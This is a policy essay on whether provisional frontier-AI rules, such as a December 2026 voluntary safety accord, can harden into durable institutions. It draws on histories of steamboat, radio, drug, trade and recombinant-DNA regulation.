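# Whether provisional AI rules can become durable institutions before deployment outpaces them

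## What makes a rule provisional, and what makes it last

Most rules for frontier AI (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) have begun as temporary arrangements. Companies made pledges, presidents signed executive orders, ministries issued interim measures, and governments opened testing offices inside existing departments. Some such arrangements become permanent law with an agency to apply it, while others lapse or end the day a new government takes office.

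On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to temporary deadlines with the Trump administration's AI task force. By 31 December they are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety, the broadcaster CNA reported, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines. Semafor's reporters thought the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, in the passage reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). It may, but federal agencies had already missed deadlines under an earlier Trump order on AI, including the Commerce Department's deadline for a review of state AI laws,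 according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor objects to a company's model when a rival is already selling an equivalent. The accord gives nobody the power to make the company wait. Administrative capacity and market pressure both affect whether an arrangement like this could come to give someone that power before AI systems are in use on a scale its drafters never considered. Administrative capacity is the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers that a public body has for applying a rule. Market pressure is the commercial gain from releasing sooner or complying less than rivals do.

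### Provisional rules, and four tests of hardening

A rule is provisional if it is voluntary, if it is temporary, or if the body that made it can withdraw it without a new law.

A pledge is the plainest case. In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden administration a list of safety promises, and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Some of the promises called for third-party oversight, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller noticed that they didn't specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. (More than three years later, outside auditing is back on the list, now with a date.)

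The executive order that followed in October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounted. An interim measure can be stricter than either. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, bind the companies they cover, but are provisional because the Cyberspace Administration and the other agencies that issued them can replace them without a legislature's approval.

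Some agencies have no basis in statute. The Commerce Department founded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute, without an act of Congress. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced voluntary agreements that gave CAISI access to several developers' models before release, the consultancy EY reported. Within a month Trump signed an order that formalized prerelease review but gave CAISI no role, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted.

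Hardening is the passage from a provisional rule to a durable institution. Four tests show how far a rule has come:

1. It has a legal basis that only a legislature can undo.
2. It has its own budget and staff.
3. Somebody has the power to obtain information under it and to impose consequences.
4. It has survived a change of government or open defiance.

Biden's order shows why the first test matters even when agencies carry out a rule well. In July 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that agencies had completed all of the order's 270-day actions on schedule. This is the administration's account of its own work, but even if it is accurate, meeting the deadlines did not protect the order from being revoked with one signature. The accord of 2026 fails the first and third tests and is too young for the fourth. There is little evidence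 on the second. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter in October, but a charter does not appropriate money.

### How the tests relate to "legalization"

The tests are a working yardstick for comparing these cases and are not based on an established scale. They most closely resemble a concept that *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out for international agreements. The paper divides legalization into three properties, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Obligation means a rule legally binds the actors it covers, so their conduct is open to legal scrutiny. Precision means the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means third parties have authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and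 possibly to make further rules.

Obligation overlaps with the first test, but the test is stricter, because an executive order can be legally binding and still be revoked the next day. Delegation overlaps with the third. Precision deliberately has no counterpart among the tests. The Sherman Antitrust Act's ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade" is very vague, yet American courts and agencies have turned it into a detailed body of law. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise, but its signatories deliberately made it non-binding. The dates of 3 December made the White House accord more precise but no more binding. They may also have added a little delegation, since an auditor hired by the company is a third party, though a weak one.

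Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition. If they had included it, nobody could have used the concept to ask whether legalization makes compliance more likely. The same objection applies to the fourth test. If "durable" partly means surviving, then the claim that durable rules survive is true by definition. We can avoid this problem by treating the first three tests as features that anyone can check on the day a rule takes effect, and the fourth as a result that remains unknown until someone defies the rule.

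Rules can also soften or stay as they are instead of hardening. Hardening went well in the ozone regime, where states began in 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which was binding but mostly urged action rather than requiring it. They added the precise Montreal Protocol two years later and then built a review system with a procedure for noncompliance. Over the same decades, the whaling regime stayed at roughly the same level of legalization even as the substance of its rules changed, and the monetary system became less legalized when governments gave up fixed exchange rates.

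### Why rules come late

The term "pacing problem," closely associated with the American legal scholar Gary Marchant, describes the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Larry Downes wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) observes that law has fairly robust methods for adapting old rules to new conditions. Courts have applied the Sherman Act, for example, to industries its drafters had never heard of. But this kind of adaptation requires somebody with the authority to do it. In international law, where courts and agencies are scarce, Abbott and colleagues note that the actors a vague norm is supposed to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. The White House accord has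 this weakness. According to CNA, the companies are to announce controls so that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". With no court or agency to rule on the phrase, the companies will largely decide what was unexpected. A rule without a strong body behind it therefore needs exact wording, which is the first kind to become outdated when technology changes quickly.

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has called this Collingridge dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem with more stress on its social causes, which seems wrong or at least misleading. A legislature that worked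 ten times faster would solve the pacing problem, but it still could not foresee a young technology's effects.

A provisional rule is a sensible response to the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, when knowledge is poor, because it is easy to make and reverse. By the time the evidence is in, customers and investors depend on the product, and turning the rule into law is politically harder than it would have been at the start. Collingridge's own remedy was trial and error, with decentralized decisions, flexible designs and innovation in steps small enough for people to learn from each one, but market pressure discourages small steps.

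### Four ways an institution changes

Few institutions go from provisional to durable in a single act. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen tie each of four modes of change to whether defenders of the status quo have strong means of blocking change and whether the rule leaves much discretion to the people who interpret and enforce it.

| Mode | What happens | Example from Mahoney and Thelen | Likely where |
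|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules attach to old ones and alter their effect | Conservatives in Europe added voluntary pensions alongside public schemes they could not dismantle | Vetoes are strong, discretion is low |
| Drift | The text stays the same while outside conditions change its effect | Japan's ruling party left Diet seats where they were as voters moved to the cities | Vetoes are strong, discretion is high |
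| Conversion | The text stays the same and people put it to a new use | New leaders turned the YMCA from a religious mission into a community organization | Vetoes are weak, discretion is high |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old | Market institutions in China and Cuba wore away state-controlled ones | Vetoes are weak, discretion is low |

Two of these have obvious AI cases. Biden's order added a layer to the company pledges of 2023, which his White House said it had "built on." What followed in 2025 was closer to displacement. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Trump directed senior officials to terminate not just that order but all the measures his predecessor had adopted to regulate advanced models.

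The right-hand column implies that making an AI rule harder to repeal also exposes it to drift. Vetoes over removing an executive order are weak, because the next president can revoke it without anyone's consent. Turning the order into a statute protects it from displacement, because vetoes over repeal are strong. But opponents who could not repeal the statute can still block every update, so as AI quickly changes, the statute gradually loses its effect while its wording stands.

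Enforcers can also strengthen a rule without changing its text. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 through a compromise that left it weak, more or less by design. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly, which produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Mahoney and Thelen, who take the case from Robert Lieberman, stress that enforcers with such discretion can also let a strong rule weaken. The commission, however, started with a statute and with courts that would hear its cases, which is more than a voluntary accord offers.

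That openness helps explain why critics can attack the same voluntary rule from opposite sides. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* collects examples from the reactions to Trump's June 2026 order. Senator Bernie Sanders objected that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Thierer objected to the "fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to exert control. Both could turn out right at different times, depending on who enforces the order and how.

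### Capability and use

The claim that "AI is moving faster than the law" conflates growth in capability with growth in deployment. Capability is what a model can do, and deployment is putting it to use, whether inside the company that built it or with outside users. A rule can fall behind one while keeping up with the other.

Growing AI capability mostly strains a rule's wording and the expertise behind it, while spreading use strains enforcement headcount and, by Collingridge's argument, makes it politically harder to act at all. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, attaches duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A hundred million extra users don't affect whether a model crosses that threshold, but a developer who finds a way to get the same dangerous capability from less computation can stay below it. For a duty on employers who use AI to screen job applicants,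 a more capable model changes little about what the employer owes the applicant, but an inspectorate staffed for two hundred employers will not cope with twenty thousand.

Most rules outside the United States and China address how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviews the primary legal texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no frontier developer of their own. Their prohibitions concern what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The counts may change because this is a working paper,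 but by the third test, most of what these governments have built to examine models is provisional.

The focus on use is practical, since these governments cannot license or tax the companies that build the models. But developers determine a model's capabilities when they train it, and every product built on the model inherits them. An inspector who looks at one application at a time may never see those capabilities.

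### When hardening is a mistake

Harder rules are not necessarily better. Abbott and colleagues expressly decline to treat more legalization as superior, and they cite work by Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin suggesting that highly legalized trade rules can create problems for liberal trade policy. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) set out the advantages of hard law but emphasize that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms. When the parties disagree about the norm itself, a soft rule may be the only one they will all accept.

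Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the laws that govern a young technology. Legislators write a statute when they know least, and the features that make it durable then make its errors hard to correct. A law that measured danger only by training computation would go on doing so after computation had stopped being a good indicator of danger. Firms that had paid to comply might well defend the law, because the cost of compliance would keep smaller rivals out.

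Sometimes a provision helps an institution last in a way its designer did not intend. In Alan Jacobs's account, as summarized by Mahoney and Thelen, Franklin Roosevelt chose to fund Social Security from contributions partly to stop populist politicians from expanding it recklessly. Long after the populists had gone, the same provision protected the program from conservatives who wanted to cut it. This was lucky, since a worse design would have been just as hard to remove.

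Keeping everything reversible also has a drawback. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled", Newsday reported. Warner, a Democrat, has an obvious interest in saying so, but by then the requirement to share test results had been gone for well over a year.

Legislatures have long used sunset clauses as a compromise between temporary and permanent rules. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The rule has statutory force until then, and legislators have to reconsider it once more is known. The drawback is that opponents can end the law by blocking its renewal, even if they lack the votes to repeal it.

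## Steamboats, radio, drugs and trade, 1838 to 1995

A law that only a legislature can repeal may still be as weak as a pledge if nobody has the job of applying it. The first US steamboat safety act, in 1838, left inspection to part-timers paid by the boat owners, and Congress did not create a proper inspectorate until fourteen years later. American rules for radio and medicines later became durable by other routes, and governments conducted world trade for 47 years under an agreement they called provisional. All four cases ended with a lasting body, so they can show how rules become durable but not how often that happens.

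### Steamboats

Passengers on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers travelled about 31 million miles by steamboat in 1825 and 385 million in 1838, according to estimates in Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). The boats used high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel and few skilled mechanics, but the boilers sometimes burst. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

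States regulated steamboats before the federal government did. Alabama required inspections in 1826, by which time 41 percent of all the steamboats ever built had sunk or been lost in some other way, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. But a state's law applied only to travel within that state. After the steamer *Home* sank off Cape Hatteras in 1837, killing 95 passengers, Charleston ordered its own inspections. According to a history from the U.S. Department of Defense, though, only the federal government could really protect people on boats that kept crossing jurisdictions. Mashaw's *Administration and "The Democracy"* (2008), a study of American administrative law before the Civil War, cites a federal court that refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat running from New Orleans to Pittsburgh because the trip passed through the waters of ten states.

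In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. Nobody knew why boilers burst. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water entering a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure, and many blamed careless crews. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. The institute's committee asked for $1,500 and set up twelve research projects. Its work between 1831 and 1836 included blowing up boilers in a quarry.

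The committee disproved both theories. Water did not decompose, and injecting it into hot steam lowered the pressure, with more water lowering it further. The experiments also showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure, so regulation had to include testing the boiler's strength as well as watching the crew. Alexander Dallas Bache, who led the work, offered Congress a draft bill of twenty sections, which according to Mashaw contained all the technical provisions that Congress finally adopted in 1852. The evidence came fairly early, contrary to Collingridge's expectation that evidence about a technology arrives too late. Congress still left most of it unused for more than a decade.

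Congress acted because of the steamboat *Moselle*, which exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people. In July it passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. An owner who needed a certificate applied to the federal district judge, who appointed one or more "skilled and competent" people as inspectors. They gave their opinion of the hull once a year and of the boilers every six months, and the owner paid each of them five dollars per inspection. The act set no test that a boiler had to pass. Beyond inspections, it relied on the threat of prosecution and lawsuits. A crew member whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour, and in a damages suit a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed that there had been none.

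Ten years later the commissioner of patents, Edmund Burke, collected complaints about the act from customs officers and others. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the people who applied to be inspectors. Since boats travelled, a captain could choose among the inspectors of several districts, and the inspectors competed for his five dollars. Juries would not convict an engineer of manslaughter for ordinary negligence. In the act's first decade federal prosecutors brought eighteen cases and won nine, and six of the nine defendants later escaped all or part of the penalty. The act had a secure legal basis, but it provided no agency, no salaried staff and nobody responsible for seeing that the inspections meant anything. (The outside auditors under the White House accord of 2026 will also take their fees from the companies they check.)

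Steamboat passenger mileage on the western rivers almost quadrupled between 1838 and 1852, to 1.42 billion, before Congress passed a better law. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the act passed.

The amending act of August 1852 replaced the inspectors' opinions with a measurement. Once a year an inspector had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its permitted working pressure. A new high-pressure boiler of the standard size had to hold 165 pounds per square inch before the owner could run it at 110. Engineers and pilots needed one-year licences, which the local board of inspectors could revoke after hearing sworn witnesses. An owner whose boat failed inspection could appeal to a supervising inspector but could not try another board until he had fixed the defects,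 so owners could no longer shop around for lenient inspectors.

The president appointed the nine supervising inspectors with the Senate's advice, at $1,500 a year plus travelling expenses. Local inspectors also drew fixed pay, and their fees went to the Treasury. The supervisors first met before the act took effect and immediately found gaps in it. Congress had created nine districts without drawing their boundaries, for example, so the supervisors drew them. Over the next few years they told local boards to require spark arresters on wood-burning boats and notices in every stateroom about the life preservers, neither of which the act mentioned. But the board's requests to Congress for amendments came to nothing every year until 1860, and freight boats, ferries and tugs remained under the feeble 1838 rules. Even this institution was at risk of drift, and the inspectors' rulemaking was the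 main defence against it.

The Treasury reported 315 deaths on the western rivers in the five years after the 1852 act, against 1,571 in the five years before. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the earlier figure came from newspapers, whose counts later in the decade were nearly twice the official ones. Langlois and colleagues used a better measure, explosions per million person-miles from 1825 to 1860. They regressed the logarithm of that rate on time, the age of the fleet, crowding, and an indicator for the years after each act. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 act and a large one from the 1852 act, although the rate had been falling since the 1820s. The earlier trend projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles in 1853 and 0.0037 in 1860, but the actual rate was about 0.0022 in both years. The 1852 act therefore seems to have sped up improvements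 that were already partly under way.

The estimate rests on only eight years of data after the act, and better gauges and pumps were spreading at about the same time. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal inspection, but their own figures support this only weakly. Burke's report of 1849, printed in 10,000 copies, included long extracts from the Franklin Institute study, which had a print run of 500. Yet Langlois and colleagues found no significant break in the explosion rate around 1850. If the knowledge spread slowly, its effect could be hidden in the long downward trend.

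Congress passed both acts in reaction to deadly disasters, not growing danger, since travel was becoming safer per mile. John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966) describes a change of mind about whether the federal government could interfere with private property at all, though Mashaw found little sign of constitutional doubt in the debates. The law passed after the *Moselle* disaster was weak, but by 1852 legislators had a tested set of technical rules and a record of exactly how fee-paid inspection had failed, and they passed a strong one. They also had some support from the industry. Western owners wanted the government to bear the cost of inspections, and many backed licences for engineers, perhaps because licensing stopped rivals from hiring cheaper, untrained ones. A further act in 1871 made the inspection service more permanent and placed it under a supervising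 inspector general, according to The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018).

### Radio

Unlike the steamboat judges, Herbert Hoover had a department with inspectors. As Secretary of Commerce from 1921, he administered the Radio Act of 1912, which required anyone transmitting by radio to hold a licence from his department. But Congress had written the act with ships and amateurs in mind, and it gave the secretary no grounds for refusing an applicant. Regular broadcasting to the public began around 1920, and within about two years the country had more than 500 stations. In 1923 a federal appeals court confirmed that Hoover could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, although it left him some say over the wavelength.

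Hoover filled the gap by holding four national radio conferences between 1922 and 1925, and he assigned frequencies, power and hours largely according to what the broadcasters, manufacturers and officials there agreed. The arrangement was provisional because it lasted only as long as nobody challenged it. It worked tolerably while channels were still free. By November 1925, as the Supreme Court later recounted in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), almost 600 stations occupied every available channel and another 175 applicants were waiting. The fourth conference asked Congress for legislation.

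Zenith, a radio manufacturer, had a Chicago station that was allowed to use a shared frequency for two hours a week. It moved the station without permission to a frequency that the United States had informally left to Canadian stations, and the government prosecuted. In April 1926 a federal judge in Illinois ruled that the 1912 act gave Hoover no power to restrict a station's frequency, power or hours. In July the acting attorney general agreed, and the next day Hoover gave up and appealed to stations to regulate themselves. Instead, almost 200 new stations went on the air by the following February, established ones changed frequency or raised their power as they liked, and in the larger cities stations drowned one another out.

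The economist Thomas Hazlett disputes the usual lesson. In "The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum" (1990), he argued that Hoover let order collapse when he might have fought on, and that the collapse suited both him and the big broadcasters, who wanted a statute. Hazlett also pointed out that a remedy was emerging in court. In November 1926 an Illinois state court protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station against a newcomer because the *Tribune* had used the frequency first. Within weeks Congress passed a resolution requiring licence holders to waive any such claim. So legislation was probably not the only way to end the interference, although it's hard to know whether judges could have sorted out several hundred overlapping signals case by case.

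The Radio Act of February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission of five members with power to grant, refuse and revoke licences. The House had wanted to leave licensing with the Secretary of Commerce, while the Senate preferred an independent body. They compromised by giving the commission most of its licensing power for one year, after which that power would return to the secretary. Congress then adjourned without appropriating money for the commission. The Senate had confirmed only three of the five members, and two of those three died before the end of the year. The commission relied on offices and staff from the Commerce Department.

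The commission looked very fragile on paper, with a sunset clause and almost no budget. Yet Congress extended its licensing power for a year in 1928, again in 1929, and indefinitely at the end of 1929. In 1928 southern and western members used the renewal deadline to add a requirement that the commission divide stations equally among five regional zones. Engineers disliked the requirement, but letting the licensing power lapse would have risked a return to the conditions of 1926, which everybody in the business remembered. The Communications Act of 1934 moved the commission's work, and most of the 1927 act's radio provisions, to a permanent Federal Communications Commission that also took charge of telephones and telegraphs.

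By then the older commission had also withstood challenges to its authority. In 1930 it refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas broadcaster who prescribed medicines over the air to listeners he had never examined, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. In 1933 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's decision to close two Illinois stations so that an Indiana station could use their frequency. Hoover had lost in court in 1926 over a far milder use of the same kind of power.

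A court decision ended the provisional arrangement, but the industry's own wish for order led to a lasting replacement. Broadcasters had an unusually direct reason to want a regulator, because a station that ignored the rules caused interference that ruined its competitors' broadcasts as well as its own. Even a profitable company therefore gained from enforcement that bound everyone. An AI developer that skips a safety test doesn't damage its rivals' models, and may take their customers. The broadcasters' support also shaped the regulation they got. Robert McChesney, a historian of the period, showed that the commission's 1928 reallocation favoured the large commercial stations, and many educational stations closed in the years that followed.

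### Drugs

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infection. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and nobody had tested the mixture. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested medicine was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

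The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a manufacturer to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not act within 60 days, or 180 if it asked for more time, the company could start selling the drug. The act did not require proof that the drug worked, and it let companies give doctors unapproved drugs as "investigational" samples with few restrictions. Antibiotics, steroids and tranquilizers then turned a modest trade in medicines into a large industry, and a few medical officers had to judge hundreds of applications a year within these deadlines.

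Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA, shows that reviewers asked for evidence of efficacy well before Congress required it. They argued on medical grounds that a reviewer can't say whether a drug is safe enough without knowing whether it works, since liver damage may be an acceptable risk in treating a fatal infection but not a headache. They could also declare an application incomplete, which kept the 60-day review period from running and forced the company to come back with more data. By the late 1950s, on Carpenter's account, officials had turned a notification rule into something close to a power of approval.

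This is conversion in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. Hoover had tried much the same thing with the 1912 act and lost, probably in part because he had less power than the FDA over a company's next application. He had to grant a licence to any qualified applicant, so Zenith risked little by defying him. A drug company that fought the FDA over one product would be back within a year or two with another, and the same office would read the application. Carpenter also stresses the agency's reputation. Companies, doctors and members of Congress believed that its scientists were careful, which made a public fight with them unattractive.

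In September 1960 the Cincinnati firm Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency weeks before, thought the safety data were thin and returned the application as incomplete. The company resubmitted it, and she returned it again. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients and asked what the drug might do in pregnancy. By the time its German maker withdrew it that November, thalidomide had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, and later estimates put the number worldwide above 10,000. Seventeen were born in the United States, some to mothers who had taken samples that Richardson-Merrell had given to more than 1,000 doctors in what it called an investigation of the drug.

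Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and by June 1962 his opponents had stripped most of the substance from his bill. In July the *Washington Post* told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress then passed a much stronger bill without a dissenting vote, and President Kennedy signed it in October. The amendments required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies and tightened the rules for testing on patients. They also required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell one if the agency didn't object in time.

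The remedy only loosely matched the disaster. Thalidomide worked quite well as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the 1938 act. An efficacy requirement became law after a safety scandal because it was already in the bill. It was workable because reviewers had been assessing efficacy for years, so the practice was largely established before the vote. Deaths abroad and a near miss at home led Congress to give that practice a legal basis that a hostile company, or a less determined commissioner, could no longer ignore.

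The FDA then applied the new standard to several thousand drugs that had entered the market since 1938, with panels from the National Academy of Sciences judging the evidence. Manufacturers sued, and in 1973 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's demand for controlled studies.

Whether the stronger law did patients more good than harm is disputed. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half after 1962, and he argued that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from being spared useless ones. Critics answered that the decline had begun earlier and that other countries had seen one too. Carpenter's evidence further complicates Peltzman's comparison. If reviewers were already demanding proof of efficacy in the 1950s, the policy began before the statute, and comparing the years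 before and after 1962 cannot isolate its effect.

### Trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was supposed to last a year or two, until an International Trade Organization took over. In 1947, while governments were still negotiating the organization's charter, 23 of them agreed on a package of tariff cuts and some rules to protect it. They wanted the cuts in force before the details leaked and traders began to hold back orders, and the Truman administration wanted to use its negotiating authority before it expired. So eight governments, including the United States and Britain, signed a Protocol of Provisional Application and applied the agreement from 1 January 1948.

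The International Trade Organization never came into being. More than fifty countries signed its charter at Havana in March 1948, but business groups in the United States attacked it both for restricting trade and for failing to free it, and in December 1950 Truman's administration stopped asking Congress to approve it. GATT was left without the institution it was meant to become part of, and its secretariat was formally the staff of that organization's interim commission. In its trade acts of the 1950s, Congress stated that it was neither approving nor disapproving of GATT.

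The provisional form had drawbacks. A government could leave on 60 days' notice. The protocol required members to follow many of the rules, including those on quotas and discrimination against imports, only as far as their existing laws allowed, so old protectionist statutes stayed in force for decades. A country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required a consensus that included the loser. In 1955 the United States obtained a waiver, with no end date, for its farm import restrictions, and others then saw little reason to open their own farm markets.

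Even so, the agreement lasted until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. By then it had 128 members and had been through eight rounds of negotiation. The economists Chad Bown and Douglas Irwin estimate that average tariffs among the main members were about 22 percent in 1947. After the last round, they were below 5 percent. Countries also complied more than the written rules would suggest. Robert Hudec, a trade lawyer who reviewed more than 200 complaints made from 1948 to 1989, found that the complaining country got at least part of what it wanted in roughly nine out of ten valid cases.

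GATT survived because its members kept bargaining under it out of self-interest, not because of a disaster or a court ruling. Each country had cut tariffs in exchange for cuts elsewhere, so a government that withdrew would have exposed its own exporters to retaliation. Officials in Geneva also added working practices that the original text had not provided for, such as panels of experts to hear disputes. A provisional rule can evidently last for decades when its members would lose by leaving. A voluntary AI accord lacks that protection if a company can leave without penalty and gain a few months on its rivals.

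The WTO had most of what GATT lacked. National legislatures had ratified its treaty, and a country that lost a dispute could no longer block the ruling, although it could appeal to a standing Appellate Body. That body lasted about half as long as the provisional agreement had. The United States blocked new appointments for several years, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear a case.

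## Gene research, embryos, online privacy and derivatives, 1974 to 2019

Steamboats, radio, drugs and trade each eventually had a lasting body to apply the rules. The United States never passed a separate statute on genetic research, and by 2019 Congress had still not passed a general law on online privacy. Scientists and doctors wrote the first rules for gene research and, in Britain, for research on human embryos. For websites and derivatives, the US government mostly trusted companies to regulate themselves.

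### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from two different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut, and nobody knew whether an altered strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists around the world to voluntarily pause experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee.

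Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end it. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required lab coats and no eating at the bench, while the most dangerous required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Riskier work also required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They deferred a few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* calls these rules "provisional guidelines" and the risk ratings "interim assignments", to be revised up or down with experience.

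NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee spent the rest of 1975 turning this scheme into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, was in a hurry to issue them. He recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists", and several towns were threatening to regulate or prohibit the research themselves. He published the guidelines in June 1976 without waiting for an environmental impact statement, though he knew that somebody might sue, and two groups of opponents did.

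The guidelines bound researchers only as a condition of NIH funding, and other federal agencies soon attached the same condition to their own grants. Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that most companies complied voluntarily. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, thought the arrangement worked partly because the government paid for most of the research. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he cites Martin Cline, a UCLA doctor who treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without authorization. NIH penalized Cline's existing grants and limited his access to new ones for three years. NIH could therefore punish researchers without a statute, but only if they wanted its money. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*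 recounts that the biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in NIH regulating research it also funded.

Commercial laboratories were outside this system. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter of 1974, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech two years later, and it was soon racing university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how the guidelines affected that race. Genentech's collaborators assembled the insulin gene chemically, and the guidelines restricted synthetic genes far less than genes taken from human cells. In September 1978, a Harvard team working with natural human DNA had to fly to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, to find strict enough containment. Genentech announced its success that same month.

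Congress considered rules that would cover everyone. Members introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, and some would have required laboratories to obtain licences. Fredrickson's staff had drafted a modest, temporary bill that would have overridden local rules, but Senator Edward Kennedy radically revised it. In February 1977 NIH invited leading scientists to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including heavy penalties, and they and their professional societies then lobbied hard against it. According to Johnson, none of the bills reached a floor vote. The threat of strict local rules had also eased by then. Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended a moratorium on some experiments at Harvard and MIT with an ordinance only slightly stricter than NIH's guidelines, Time's *Doomsday* reported.

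In 1978 Britain used an existing workplace safety act to require laboratories, including commercial ones, to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation work. This avoided the gap that Congress left and didn't require a new act of Parliament.

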